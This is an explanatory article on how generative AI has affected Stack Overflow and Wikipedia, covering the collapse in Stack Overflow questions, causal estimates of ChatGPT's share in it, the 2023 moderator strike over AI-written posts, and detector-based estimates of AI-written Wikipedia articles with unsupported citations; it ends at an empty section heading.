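# Generative AI's effects on Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and the knowledge commons

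## How Stack Overflow and Wikipedia work, and where generative AI touches them

Stack Overflow is a public question-and-answer website for computer programmers, and Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that anyone can edit. Volunteers wrote nearly everything on both. Programmers have posted tens of millions of questions and answers on Stack Overflow since 2008. Wikipedia, which began in 2001, has more than seven million articles in English and editions in some 300 other languages. Both sites give their text away, and AI developers used it to train the large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. LLMs are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. The chatbots now answer many of the questions that used to send people to the two sites.

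How much this matters depends on how each site turns volunteer work into public knowledge, and they go about it quite differently.

### Stack Overflow

In the early 2000s, programmers who searched the web for help often landed on Experts Exchange, which charged money to read its answers. Joel Spolsky and Jeff Atwood founded Stack Overflow as a free alternative, as Spolsky recounts in *The Stack Overflow Age* (2018) on his blog, Joel on Software. He estimated that for every person who asks a question, about 1,000 later find the answers through a search engine. The founders therefore built the site for these later searchers, sometimes at the expense of the person asking with an urgent problem. Within months of the launch, search engines were bringing 81% of the site's traffic, according to *Stack Overflow is a Wiki* (2008), on the same blog.

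A user posts a question and tags it with the programming language or tool it concerns, and other users post answers. (A "post" is either a question or an answer, so counts of posts and counts of questions are different measures.) Users vote posts up or down, and the votes determine the order in which answers appear. The asker can also mark one answer as accepted, which shows only that it solved that person's problem, and other users may score a different answer higher. The site awards a Populist badge for an answer that becomes the highest-scoring one on its page and has more than double the score of an accepted answer that itself scored more than 10. Stack Overflow (2026) counted 21 users who earned the badge in February 2026, and observed that some such answers replace outdated solutions. Voting stays open indefinitely and other users can edit old posts, so a page can keep improving for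 years after the asker has left.

Upvotes on a post earn its author reputation, a score that both rewards users and qualifies them to help run the site. Stack Overflow's *A Theory of Moderation* (2009) lists the thresholds: users can flag posts at 15 points, edit anyone's questions and answers at 2,000, vote to close questions at 3,000, and vote to delete them at 10,000. The system was meant to spread moderation over thousands of small contributions. Earning moderation powers this way is unusual among large platforms. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Didn't Start the Fire* that existing moderators or company staff appoint moderators on Reddit, whereas on Stack Overflow and its sister sites most of the powers are open to anyone who earns the points.

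Much of that work consists of closing questions, including duplicates. A user who notices that someone has already asked the same thing, perhaps in different words, can vote to close the new question and link it to the old one. The question closes once enough voters agree, or at once if the asker accepts that it is a duplicate or if a moderator or a recognised expert in one of the question's tags votes to close it. Users can then add new answers only to the older page. The closed question usually stays up. According to the community's guidance on Meta Stack Exchange, the discussion site where users settle such rules, people search for the same answer in different words, and differently worded duplicates help them find it. A duplicate therefore adds little except another way to find existing answers, so it matters whether the questions people now take to chatbots are mostly duplicates or mostly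 new.

A small number of volunteer moderators, whom the community normally elects, have more powers than ordinary users. A single moderator's vote closes or deletes a post immediately, and moderators can also lock posts and suspend users. *How to fix Stack Overflow* (lunarwatcher, 2024) put their number at 27, including its own author, which is very few for a site of this size. Moderators depend on other users to flag problems, and they handle what ordinary voting cannot.

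In Joel on Software's *Strange and maddening rules* (2018), Spolsky conceded that the procedure for asking a first question on Stack Overflow can seem unnecessary or plain weird to a novice. He thought rudeness to newcomers was an even bigger obstacle and was driving away future contributors. He wrote this more than four years before ChatGPT came out, so any attempt to attribute a fall in questions to AI has to separate its effect from that of these older problems. The company has since loosened the format. On February 19, 2026, it let all users ask open-ended questions, which invite opinion and experience, on a site that had long insisted on a single right answer. That month it also released a test version of a redesigned site, with a full launch planned for April 2026.

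"The company" here is Stack Overflow's commercial owner, formerly Stack Exchange, Inc., which also runs more than 170 similar sites on subjects from mathematics to English usage. In June 2021 Prosus, a Dutch internet group, agreed to buy it for about US$1.8 billion. Stack Overflow was still in the Prosus portfolio in early 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. The company employs the engineers and a group of community managers, who mediate between management and the volunteers. It can also overrule the volunteers on policy, which became important once AI-written answers arrived.

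### Wikipedia

Wikipedia consists of articles, normally one per subject, and has no scores or accepted answers. Readers can edit most articles directly. The software keeps every earlier version, so anyone can inspect or undo a change, and editors discuss disagreements on the article's discussion page. Most people who edit do so only a handful of times, but a few volunteers make thousands of edits a month.

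Wikipedia relies on a rule called verifiability, which says that readers must be able to check claims against a reliable published source. An editor who adds a claim that others have challenged, or are likely to challenge, must cite that source beside it. The editor's own expertise does not count as a source. On Stack Overflow, by contrast, an experienced programmer may answer from memory, and the test is whether the code works. Wikipedia editors may remove a statement that has no source, even if it is true, or one whose source does not support it, a fault they label "failed verification". Finding that fault is slow because a footnote looks the same whether or not its source supports the sentence, so somebody has to open the source and read it.

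Administrators are experienced editors to whom the community has given extra tools for deleting pages, protecting them from editing and blocking users. They have no greater say than anyone else over what an article should contain. Most contested deletions go through a public discussion. An editor nominates the article, others argue for keeping or removing it, and after about a week someone uninvolved, usually an administrator, decides which side has the better case under Wikipedia's policies rather than counting votes. In a short list of clear-cut cases, such as vandalism and blatant advertising, an administrator can delete a page on sight, which Wikipedians call speedy deletion. The week-long discussions are reasonable when doubtful articles arrive slowly but become a burden when people can produce them in seconds.

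The Wikimedia Foundation, a San Francisco non-profit funded mainly by donations, owns the servers, maintains the software and handles legal threats. It sets general terms of use, but the volunteers of each language edition write their own content rules, so the English Wikipedia can restrict AI-written text while another edition permits it. The Foundation sells no advertising, but it still needs people to visit the site and notice that they are on Wikipedia, because its donors are mostly readers.

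### The commons and its licence

Both sites are knowledge commons, stores of knowledge that a community writes and maintains and that anyone may read and reuse. Economists would also call their text a public good, because one person's use takes nothing from another's and nobody is shut out. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) call such online repositories "digital public goods".

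A million people or programs can read a Stack Overflow answer about sorting a list without using it up. The word "commons" can therefore mislead, because it recalls the story of a shared pasture where each farmer adds another cow until the grass runs out. PPC Land applies that story to Stack Overflow, writing of a "tragedy-of-the-commons dynamic". A knowledge commons can decay only if people stop adding to it, stop correcting it, or can no longer pay to keep it online. Unlike the text, volunteers' hours and server capacity are limited, so one use leaves less for others.

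Text on both sites can be reused under Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike (CC BY-SA), a standard public licence that authors attach to their work. It lets anyone copy, share and adapt the text, including for profit, if they credit the source and release any adaptation they publish under the same or a compatible licence. Stack Overflow (2009) specified that anyone republishing its posts must give credit by linking to the original question and to the profiles of everyone who took part.

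With that announcement, the company released a free download of all the site's public data, which it planned to renew every two months. Wikipedia publishes similar bulk copies. These were close to ideal for developers of language models, which learn by predicting the next words in long stretches of text. The downloads contained enormous amounts of text in tidy files, already sorted by people who cared whether it was right. Stack Overflow's data paired questions with answers and included votes showing which answers other programmers preferred. Wikipedia supplied edited prose on almost every subject, in hundreds of languages, and developers trained most of the early large models on its text.

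It is not entirely clear whether the licence covers this use. PPC Land interprets it as permission to train models on Stack Overflow's posts. But its conditions apply when someone shares the text or an adaptation of it, and a chatbot seldom reproduces a whole page. It produces new sentences from patterns across many pages, usually without naming their authors. Countries' copyright laws differ on whether such an answer counts as an adaptation and whether training requires a licence at all. Some AI companies have signed agreements to pay the sites' owners for more convenient access.

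### Three channels

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, can affect such a commons in three ways.

Generative AI can reduce contributions. A programmer who asks a chatbot in private does not post the question in public, so nobody answers it there and no later searcher finds it. This substitution differs from earlier shifts between websites because the exchange leaves no public record. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that the company running the model owns the record of the conversation and may learn from it, while its competitors and the public cannot. The loss is small if the question was a duplicate and larger if it was new.

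AI can also add text to these sites. A chatbot can write a plausible answer or encyclopedia article in seconds, but a volunteer may need an hour to show that it is wrong. Stack Overflow's reputation points give people a reason to post many such answers. Experts Exchange had a similar problem, according to Spolsky's history of the site. It gave free membership to people who answered enough questions, but those who wanted it most were not the best programmers, and they wrote poor answers to get it. On Wikipedia the greater danger is in the footnotes, because a model can cite an invented source, or a real one that does not support the claim. Both communities have restricted AI-written text, but someone still has to enforce the restrictions.

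The third way generative AI affects these sites is by changing their traffic. When a chatbot or a search engine's AI summary answers a question directly, fewer people follow the link to the source. Some of those missing visitors would have corrected a mistake, joined as editors or donated. AI companies also send crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, which add to a site's server costs without bringing it readers.

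The channels reinforce one another. A site with fewer readers will probably recruit fewer contributors, and volunteers who remove machine-written answers have less time to write good ones.

### Estimating an effect

A fall in activity after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 does not by itself show that ChatGPT caused it. Stack Overflow might have shrunk anyway, for example because newcomers felt unwelcome or because earlier users had already asked the common questions. To separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes, researchers most often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the affected site with the change at a similar site that AI should have affected less.

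In an invented example, a site receives 100 posts a week before a chatbot appears and 70 afterwards, while a comparison site goes from 100 to 90. If the first site would have followed the same trend without the chatbot, it would have received 90 posts. It received 70, so the estimated effect of the chatbot is a fall of about 22% (1 − 70/90), which is smaller than the raw fall of 30%.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues apply the same reasoning to many weeks and several sites at once, with the equation

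log(Posts) = α + λ + β × Treated + ε

Here α is the usual size of each site, λ is anything that affects all the sites in a given week, such as a Christmas lull, and ε is random variation. "Treated" equals 1 for Stack Overflow in the weeks after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β captures the extra change at Stack Overflow. Because the equation uses logarithms, β measures a proportional change. In the invented case it would be log 0.70 − log 0.90, about −0.25, which converts back to the same 22% fall.

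The estimate assumes that the two sites would have moved in parallel without AI. Suppose the first site was already declining and would have dropped to 80 anyway. The true effect is then 1 − 70/80, or 12.5%, and the method wrongly attributes the rest of the estimated effect to the chatbot. Researchers can check whether the sites moved together before the release, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues do week by week, but no check can show what would have happened afterwards without it.

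A different problem arises if AI also affects the comparison site. Suppose that site would have had 95 posts without the chatbot instead of 90. The first site should then be compared with 95, which makes the true effect about 26% rather than the estimated 22%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore chose comparison sites where they expected ChatGPT to have little influence. They used two mathematics forums, because the free version was then poor at advanced mathematics, and two programming forums aimed at Russia and China, where OpenAI does not officially offer ChatGPT. People in both countries can still reach it with some effort, which probably makes the estimated effect smaller than the true one. The estimate could instead be too large if people who left the first site took their questions to the comparison site, because the comparison site's gains would widen the gap between the two.

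## The fall in questions and answers on Stack Overflow

Programmers posted 207,169 questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014, the site's busiest month, and 969 in September 2026. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) takes both figures from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying a copy of the site's database. Its data run to October 24, 2026, by which date programmers had posted 808 questions that month, a pace of roughly 1,000 for the full month.

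| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,175 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Annual totals stayed above two million from 2013 to 2017 and peaked at 2,183,926 in 2016, two years after the record month, according to PPC Land. By 2022 the total had fallen to 1,336,266, an average drop of about 8% a year, despite a brief rise during the first year of the pandemic. It then fell by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. The decline began before ChatGPT, but it became several times faster afterwards and kept accelerating.

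### Why published counts disagree

Other published figures for the same months differ, mostly because the Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions and people keep deleting them. Counts for recent months change the most, so a month that has just ended looks busier than it will a few months later. In early August, PPC Land reported 1,442 questions for July 2026, and by late October the count had dropped to 1,175. Counts for old months change little. Simov Labs' *Data Intelligence Report* (2026), which used data ending in 2022, gives 209,224 questions for March 2014, only 1% more than the current count.

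The question count for December 2025 is less certain. *Stack Overflow Hits Lowest Activity Level in Nearly Two Decades* gives 3,862, PPC Land's August data gives 3,314, and the October data gives 4,166. Deletions can explain the drop to 3,314 but not the later rise to 4,166.

Opinion-based questions, which the company introduced as an experiment in late 2025, may explain the difference. In *Modernizing curation*, staff member Hoid reported more than 1,600 of them after about two months. That is about 800 a month, close to the increase of 852 in the count for December 2025 between the August and October queries. The count for June 2026 rose by 629 over the same interval, while those for March 2014 and December 2024, which predate the experiment, each fell by a few. This pattern would be expected if the earlier query missed opinion-based questions and the later one included them, although neither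 PPC Land nor Cornelißen documents such a change.

A count of 6,866 questions for December 2025 has also circulated. It may include deleted questions, since wiert.me points to a second public query that counts them. On January 5, 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* gave the lowest figure, about 300 a month, but it mistook the count for the first few days of January for a monthly total. January ended with nearly 3,000 questions.

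### How much of the early fall ChatGPT caused

To separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow from January 2022 to May 2023 with those on four sites they expected ChatGPT to affect little. These were Mathematics (for university-level questions), MathOverflow (for research mathematics), the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese programming site Segmentfault.

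Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after the release. They had previously been falling by about 7,000 a year, so the six-month drop equalled nearly three years of the earlier decline. Relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by an estimated average of 15% (β = −0.163, converted as 1 − e^−0.163). The standard error of 0.058 gives a wide 95% confidence interval, from roughly 5% to 24%.

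The average understates the eventual fall, because people took time to adopt ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated the effect week by week and found that the gap began to widen steadily about eight weeks after the release. It levelled off at around 25% in late April 2023, when traffic to ChatGPT was at a peak.

The evidence is weaker for questions alone. The estimated average loss is 10% (β = −0.105, standard error 0.060), but the true change could be between a 20% fall and a very small rise. The result is significant only at the 10% level, so chance alone would produce an effect this large up to one time in ten. Answers seem to have fallen more than questions in those first months, especially among experienced users. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering became less rewarding as fewer programmers were around to notice.

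Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider their 25% estimate a lower bound on the loss of posts, since ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too. Any chatbot-written answers that users pasted into Stack Overflow would also have hidden part of the loss. Calling the estimate a lower bound assumes that Stack Overflow was not already heading for a steeper fall than the other sites. They checked this by allowing each site its own trend and extending the data back to 2019, and the results held up.

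By 2024, capable models were available in Russia and China and had become much better at mathematics, so none of the four sites could still be used to estimate what would have happened without AI. Most of the fall from 109,120 monthly questions to 969 took place after May 2023, and no estimate of this kind covers that part of the decline.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found a similar fall in posts, of about 20% within 15 weeks. Burtch and colleagues used a different method, a synthetic control, which is an artificial comparison series built to match the site's behaviour before the release. The two studies disagree about newcomers. Burtch and colleagues found a sharp fall in posts by new users, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated a fall of only 8% among people posting for the first time, compared with about 22% among those with 1 to 100 earlier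 posts and 15% among those with more. The disagreement is unresolved, and it matters because a site needs newcomers to replace the people who leave.

In a May 2023 survey of 89,184 developers, ChatGPT users were only 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute to Stack Overflow every week than otherwise similar developers. The true difference may be larger, because Stack Overflow recruited respondents largely through its own site, and people who had stopped visiting were less likely to take part.

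ChatGPT does not appear to have drawn away mainly bad questions, a loss that would have mattered little. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured each post's score, upvotes minus downvotes, five weeks after it appeared. The share of questions with negative scores did not fall, and the pattern for answers stayed the same. Duplicates cannot explain much of the loss either, because the researchers cite an estimate that they make up only about 3% of posts. Even if every duplicate had disappeared, most of the 25% loss would remain.

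### Strict moderation as a rival explanation

Many programmers blame the site itself for the decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates it from 2014, when the company made moderation more efficient and users began closing questions faster and more often. Its author stopped asking questions around then because the site felt unwelcoming. The article also notes that the fall sped up in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

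Users still complain about closed questions. In *bye stack overflow* (2026), a member of more than 15 years announced that he was leaving after other users closed a question that a software maintainer was willing and able to answer. Hoid said that 40–50% of new questions each month end up closed, and compared the system to a dam built for floods that is still standing in a drought. In early 2026, Stack Overflow staff proposed relying less on closing, which they called "a significant cause of friction" for both the people asking and the people reviewing.

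Moderation is a good explanation for part of the slow decline before 2022. It may also have lowered the recorded totals, since the Data Explorer omits whatever users delete. But it is a poor explanation for the faster decline after November 2022. The site had been strict for years while questions fell by about 8% a year, and strictness alone doesn't explain why they fell by 41% in 2023. Three of the four comparison sites also belong to the Stack Exchange network and use similar systems of points and closing votes, yet their activity did not drop in the same way.

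Differences between programming languages also favour the AI explanation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated the change in trend for 69 languages and related tools. Posts fell most for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, and tended to fall more for languages with more projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code (the correlation was −0.45). Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on graphics chips, may have increased as interest in AI grew. ChatGPT had more training material for popular languages, so it could presumably answer questions about them better. Stack Overflow's rules for closing questions are the same for every language, so strict moderation would not obviously produce this pattern.

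Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, found that question volumes fell in all 30 languages they examined, generally most steeply in those that had the most questions before ChatGPT. By November 2025, the combined volume was about 80% below the level projected from the earlier trend. Because this estimate doesn't use a comparison site, it also includes the effects of other changes after 2022.

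In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg warns against attributing all of the change since 2022 to AI, partly because of the 2023 moderators' strike and changes in the policy on AI-written posts. The strike came after the period that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied, so it cannot have caused the 25% fall they found, but it may have contributed to the later fall. Years of strict moderation probably also added to AI's effect, because people who expect other users to close their questions have more to gain by asking a chatbot.

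### Easy and difficult questions

The fall in questions would matter less if programmers still brought the difficult ones to the site. To check whether they do, Han and colleagues randomly sampled 30 Python questions a day from November 2020 to November 2025, 54,600 in all, and had an LLM classify them as basic, intermediate or advanced. The advanced share rose from 15% to 53.8% over the three years after ChatGPT's release, while the basic share fell to about 6.7%, from an average of 33.5% before the release.

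Difficulty is hard to judge, and Han and colleagues checked the LLM's labels rather leniently. Four people graded 324 questions, but the check used only the 124 on which all four agreed, which were presumably the clearest cases. Han and colleagues also counted the branches and loops in the code that people post with their questions, which doesn't require judging difficulty. Across 13 languages, this number rose by only about 5% relative to the earlier trend. This supports the direction of the change but suggests that the remaining questions changed less than the rise to 53.8% implies.

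Easy questions declined mainly in well-covered subjects. Among the most common fifth of tags, the shares of basic and intermediate questions fell significantly faster after ChatGPT's release. Among the rarest fifth, the changes in those shares were not statistically significant. The share of advanced questions rose in both groups. A chatbot trained on thousands of similar questions can answer a beginner's question about a common library, but it has less training data on an obscure one.

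All these are shares of a total that was shrinking fast. The monthly counts give a rough idea of the actual numbers, if the Python shares hold for the whole site:

- In November 2022, 15% of 109,120 questions is about 16,400 advanced questions.
- In December 2025, 53.8% of 4,166 questions is about 2,200.

The number of advanced questions therefore fell by about 86%, even though their share more than tripled. At the higher share, the site would have needed some 30,400 questions a month to keep the number of advanced questions steady, and it was already getting far fewer than that in December 2024. The conclusion that advanced questions declined does not depend much on how the LLM graded the recent questions, because even if every question in December 2025 had been advanced, there would have been only a quarter as many advanced questions as three years earlier. Basic questions fell by 99%,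 from around 36,500 a month to under 300.

In an October 2026 reply to predictions of the site's death, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow reported that 64% of respondents to its latest survey visited less often for simple questions. The company added that developers say they are asking more advanced questions. The remaining questions may well be harder on average, but programmers are posting far fewer hard questions on the public site than they did in 2022.

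### The people who answer

Difficult questions also need people who can answer them. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) grouped 926,739 users by what they had posted in the year before ChatGPT. Users with at least ten posts were classed as "consumers" if at least 80% of their posts were questions and "producers" if at least 80% were answers. Consumers made up 1.2% of all users and producers 2.2%, while about 95% had posted too little to classify. Kim and colleagues then followed the groups until November 2023.

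The producers' weekly answers per person, which were about 3.8 at the start of the study, immediately fell by about 0.2 and then declined faster than before. The consumers asked fewer questions but, on average, posted more answers. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a shift from asking to answering, which ChatGPT may have made easier. Askers accepted a smaller share of the consumers' answers than before and a larger share of the producers' answers.

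The study's breakdown of the consumers suggests a less hopeful reading, in which few of them took up answering after the release. Before it, 7,308 consumers had posted at least one answer. Afterwards only 3,413 did, of whom 611 had not answered before. The other 2,802 answered at almost exactly the same rate as before, and most of those who stopped had answered only occasionally, so their departure raised the average. Some would have stopped even without ChatGPT, but the study has no comparison site to show how many.

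The most skilled contributors also appear to be leaving. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found high-reputation users withdrawing at an accelerating rate. This fits the drop in producers' answers better than it fits del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' figures, in which users with more than 100 posts cut back less than those with 11 to 100. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because Ching defines experts by reputation points and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues define them by number of posts.

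Experts also matter for the questions they ask. In the year after ChatGPT's release, 3.3% of producers' questions carried a tag created since the release, compared with 1.9% of consumers' questions. Kim and colleagues conclude that producers increasingly asked about novel topics. Their figures show that producers' questions were more often about such topics than consumers' were, but they don't show an increase, because nobody could have used those tags before the release.

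The existing archive is least able to replace questions about new tools. Old answers also go out of date. Cornelißen recalls how useful it was to find a comment under one warning that it no longer worked from version 3 onward. Someone has to try the old solution and report on the page that it fails, and a programmer who asks a chatbot instead may never open that page.

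## AI-written posts and articles, and how volunteers respond

Some people who still post on Stack Overflow paste in answers from a chatbot, and some Wikipedia editors paste in chatbot-written paragraphs or whole articles. This text takes far longer to check than to produce, and its mistakes are hard to spot from the writing because chatbots are as fluent when they are wrong as when they are right. Volunteers on both sites therefore wanted to remove AI-written text without checking every claim, which saves time only if they can tell which text is AI-written.

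### The ban on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT-written posts in December 2022, within a week of the chatbot's release. Its moderators said that the answers were often wrong but looked right at first glance, and that users were flooding the site with them. Many of these users were newcomers trying to gain reputation points quickly, according to Wu and colleagues.

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) later tested ChatGPT on 517 Stack Overflow questions and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. In a small user study, participants overlooked the errors 39% of the time. The study used an early version of ChatGPT, and current models are far more accurate.

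The ban was always based on more than accuracy. The site's help page also explains that readers expect answers from people and that anyone who wanted a chatbot's answer could already have asked for one elsewhere, an argument that applies even when the chatbot is right.

The ban may have improved the remaining answers. *Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a Reddit forum, and found that answers on Stack Overflow became longer and received more upvotes after the ban. Users also posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people posted for the first time. But ChatGPT had come out days before the ban, and the comparison removes its effect only if it drew people away from both sites equally. The fall in posting is therefore weak evidence that the ban itself put people off. A second test, using Italy's temporary national ban on ChatGPT, supported the results, although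 a country losing access to a chatbot is not quite the same as a site prohibiting its answers.

### The 2023 strike

After the first ban, the company let the volunteers on each site in its network decide whether to allow AI-written posts. But on May 29, 2023, staff privately told moderators to stop suspending people for AI-written posts and to ignore reports based on intuition or on AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. The company would accept only an author's freely given admission as evidence, though it counted obvious chatbot text left in a post, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff date, as an admission. It published the instruction on Meta Stack Exchange two months later.

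Staff had tried several detectors on posts that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. The detectors wrongly flagged 32% of the posts (±6 percentage points). Requiring several detectors to agree reduced this rate to about 12%, which the company still considered too high.

Even a false positive rate of 12% would cause serious harm if moderators relied on detectors alone. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 posts are AI-written and the detectors catch all of them. At 12%, they would also flag 108 of the 900 human-written posts, so moderators would be wrong about more than half of the people they accused. At 32%, they would be wrong about three-quarters or so.

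The company also suspected bias against people who write English as a second language. It had no data on native languages, so it compared countries. Relative to their share of participation, users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as expected, users in India 1.75 times as many, and users in the United States 0.6 times as many. Staff blamed the detectors and cited research in which these tools misclassified roughly 45–80% of writing by non-native speakers. One commenter objected that people in some countries might use chatbots more. People writing in a second language do have an obvious reason to ask a chatbot for help, and the suspension figures alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

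The moderators replied that they had mostly not been using detectors. In discussion posts that Wu and colleagues analysed, moderators said they relied mainly on rules of thumb. If so, the detectors' error rate is weak evidence of how often moderators suspended the wrong person. Nobody had measured how often that happened, and the company was still designing a test of moderators' accuracy when the dispute ended.

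Moderators also objected to the secrecy. IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) reported that on May 30 the company posted a milder public version of the policy, which called for a "very strict standard of evidence" before suspending a user. The company barred moderators from revealing that their actual instructions went much further. According to the news site DevClass, moderators' two main complaints were that they could no longer check quality properly and that the company had imposed the policy without consulting them.

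On June 5, moderators and users across the network went on strike and published an open letter. By the previous evening, 220 people had already signed it, including 60 serving moderators, and hundreds more signed over the following weeks. Striking moderators stopped handling flags, and many ordinary users stopped posting and voting. Volunteers also switched off SmokeDetector, a program they run to find spam, and users noticed much more spam on the sites.

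Three elected representatives of the strikers negotiated with three staff members and reached an agreement on August 2. Moderators could again remove a post as AI-written if it showed one strong sign or several weaker ones. The list of signs is secret because moderators feared that people would use it to disguise their posts. The company promised moderators at least seven business days to comment on any binding network-wide policy. It also withdrew the May instruction, and the vice-president who wrote it apologised on Meta Stack Exchange to moderators who had felt accused of racism. The organisers ended the strike on August 7.

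Wu and colleagues conclude that AI triggered the strike but years of lost trust were the deeper cause. They analysed 2,070 messages and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Many interviewees traced the breakdown to 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator without warning. One former moderator thought the same dispute over AI would not have led to a strike in 2015. The interviews took place at least a year after the strike, and the researchers approached 195 people, so people with long-held grievances may have been the most willing to talk. Still, moderators gave much the same explanation in public during the strike. In *Reshaping platform governmentality* (2026), Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues also interpret the strike as a struggle over who governs the platform.

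Some users who broke the ban did not know about it. Stack Exchange (2024) tested a banner reminding users of the rule and found that it reduced the number of posts flagged as AI-written without significantly changing how many questions received answers. The ban was still in force when the company later began testing AI-written answers on three of its smaller sites, according to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*. Volunteers still had to check these answers, which stayed hidden until a user with at least 50 reputation points approved them.

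### How many new Wikipedia articles are AI-written

The best-known estimate of AI-written articles on Wikipedia comes from Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. They adjusted two detectors to flag about 1% of a sample of articles from before March 2022, when few people were using language models to write, then ran them on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. GPTZero, a commercial detector, flagged 156 (5.36%), and Binoculars, an open-source one, flagged 96 (3.3%).

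Brooks and colleagues subtract the 1% of expected false alarms from GPTZero's result and call the remaining 4.36% a lower bound, because detectors also miss some AI-written text. A simple equation shows how far the true share could be from this figure:

share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

The detector flagged 5.36% of articles. At a false positive rate of 1%, the true share of AI-written articles is 4.4% if the detector catches all of them, 6.3% if it catches 70%, and 8.9% if it catches half.

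The 4.36% figure is therefore a reasonable lower bound if the detector makes false alarms equally often on new and old articles. The more widely quoted 5% is not a lower bound, because it includes false alarms. If GPTZero wrongly flagged 2% of the new human-written articles instead of 1%, the true share could be as low as 3.4%. Brooks and colleagues considered whether years of editing had made the older articles different, and found that heavily edited articles scored slightly higher for AI. This suggests that the false alarm rate on new articles is, if anything, lower.

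Detectors can also mistake machine translation for AI-written text. Of the 45 English articles that both detectors flagged, users had labelled three as translations.

The 5% estimate from Brooks and colleagues covers only new Wikipedia articles from a single month, but people sometimes apply it to the whole site. Most of the encyclopedia's articles are older than ChatGPT, so the sitewide share was almost certainly far lower. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) contrasts a 5% figure for Wikipedia, which appears to come from Brooks and colleagues, with estimates of up to 40% for LinkedIn, and credits volunteer moderators with much of the difference.

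Brooks and colleagues also read the 45 articles that both detectors had flagged. Eight promoted a business, website or organisation. One of these described a British estate with supposedly notable former residents, and the moderator who deleted it noted that the house was "coincidentally up for sale at the moment". Eight more pushed a political viewpoint. One user changed the listed outcome of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory" and, within an hour, created an AI-written article about the same conflict. Other articles were well organised and well sourced, apparently because people who knew the subject had used a chatbot to help write them.

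### Footnotes that do not support the text

English articles that either detector flagged had about 0.67 footnotes per sentence, compared with 0.97 for new articles in general. But footnote counts don't show whether the sources support the text. Wiki Education, a non-profit whose programmes bring in about 19% of the English Wikipedia's new active editors, checked this by hand. In 2025 it used a detector called Pangram to screen 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022, and Pangram flagged 178 (5.8%). About half the staff then spent a month comparing the flagged articles with their sources.

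Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, reports invented sources in only 7% of the flagged articles, although the staff had expected to find them. More than two-thirds of the articles failed verification, meaning that they cited real, relevant-looking sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence. Such errors are much harder to catch than invented sources, which a quick search will often expose. Wiki Education spent far more time cleaning up the articles than the participants had probably spent creating them.

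Wiki Education does not report checking any unflagged articles in the same way. Students who write their own text also misread sources and put footnotes in the wrong place, so the review can't show how much AI increased the failure rate. Human-written articles probably wouldn't often fail in nearly every cited sentence, but even a small comparison sample would have made the evidence much stronger.

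Pangram seems to rarely mistake ordinary human-written Wikipedia prose for AI output. Researchers ran student edits from 2015 up to the release of ChatGPT through it, without giving the dates, and it classified all of them as human-written. The 32% error rate that Stack Exchange found in 2023 was far higher. Detectors have improved since then, and encyclopedia paragraphs are probably easier to classify than short technical posts. Pangram still made mistakes on bibliographies and outlines, which contain little continuous prose.

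From mid-2025, Wiki Education told participants never to paste chatbot text into Wikipedia, and automatically emailed those whose edits were flagged by the AI detector Pangram. That autumn, 5% of participants added flagged text to live articles, whereas Wiki Education had expected 25% from the earlier trend. In July 2026, Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* reported that the flagged share of text in its student programme had fallen to just above 10%, after peaking in spring 2025. This figure includes drafts and exercises, so it is not comparable with the 5%. The fall suggests that the guidance worked, but some students may instead have learned to disguise AI-written text. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to measure how much Pangram misses.

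### Wikipedia's rules and tools

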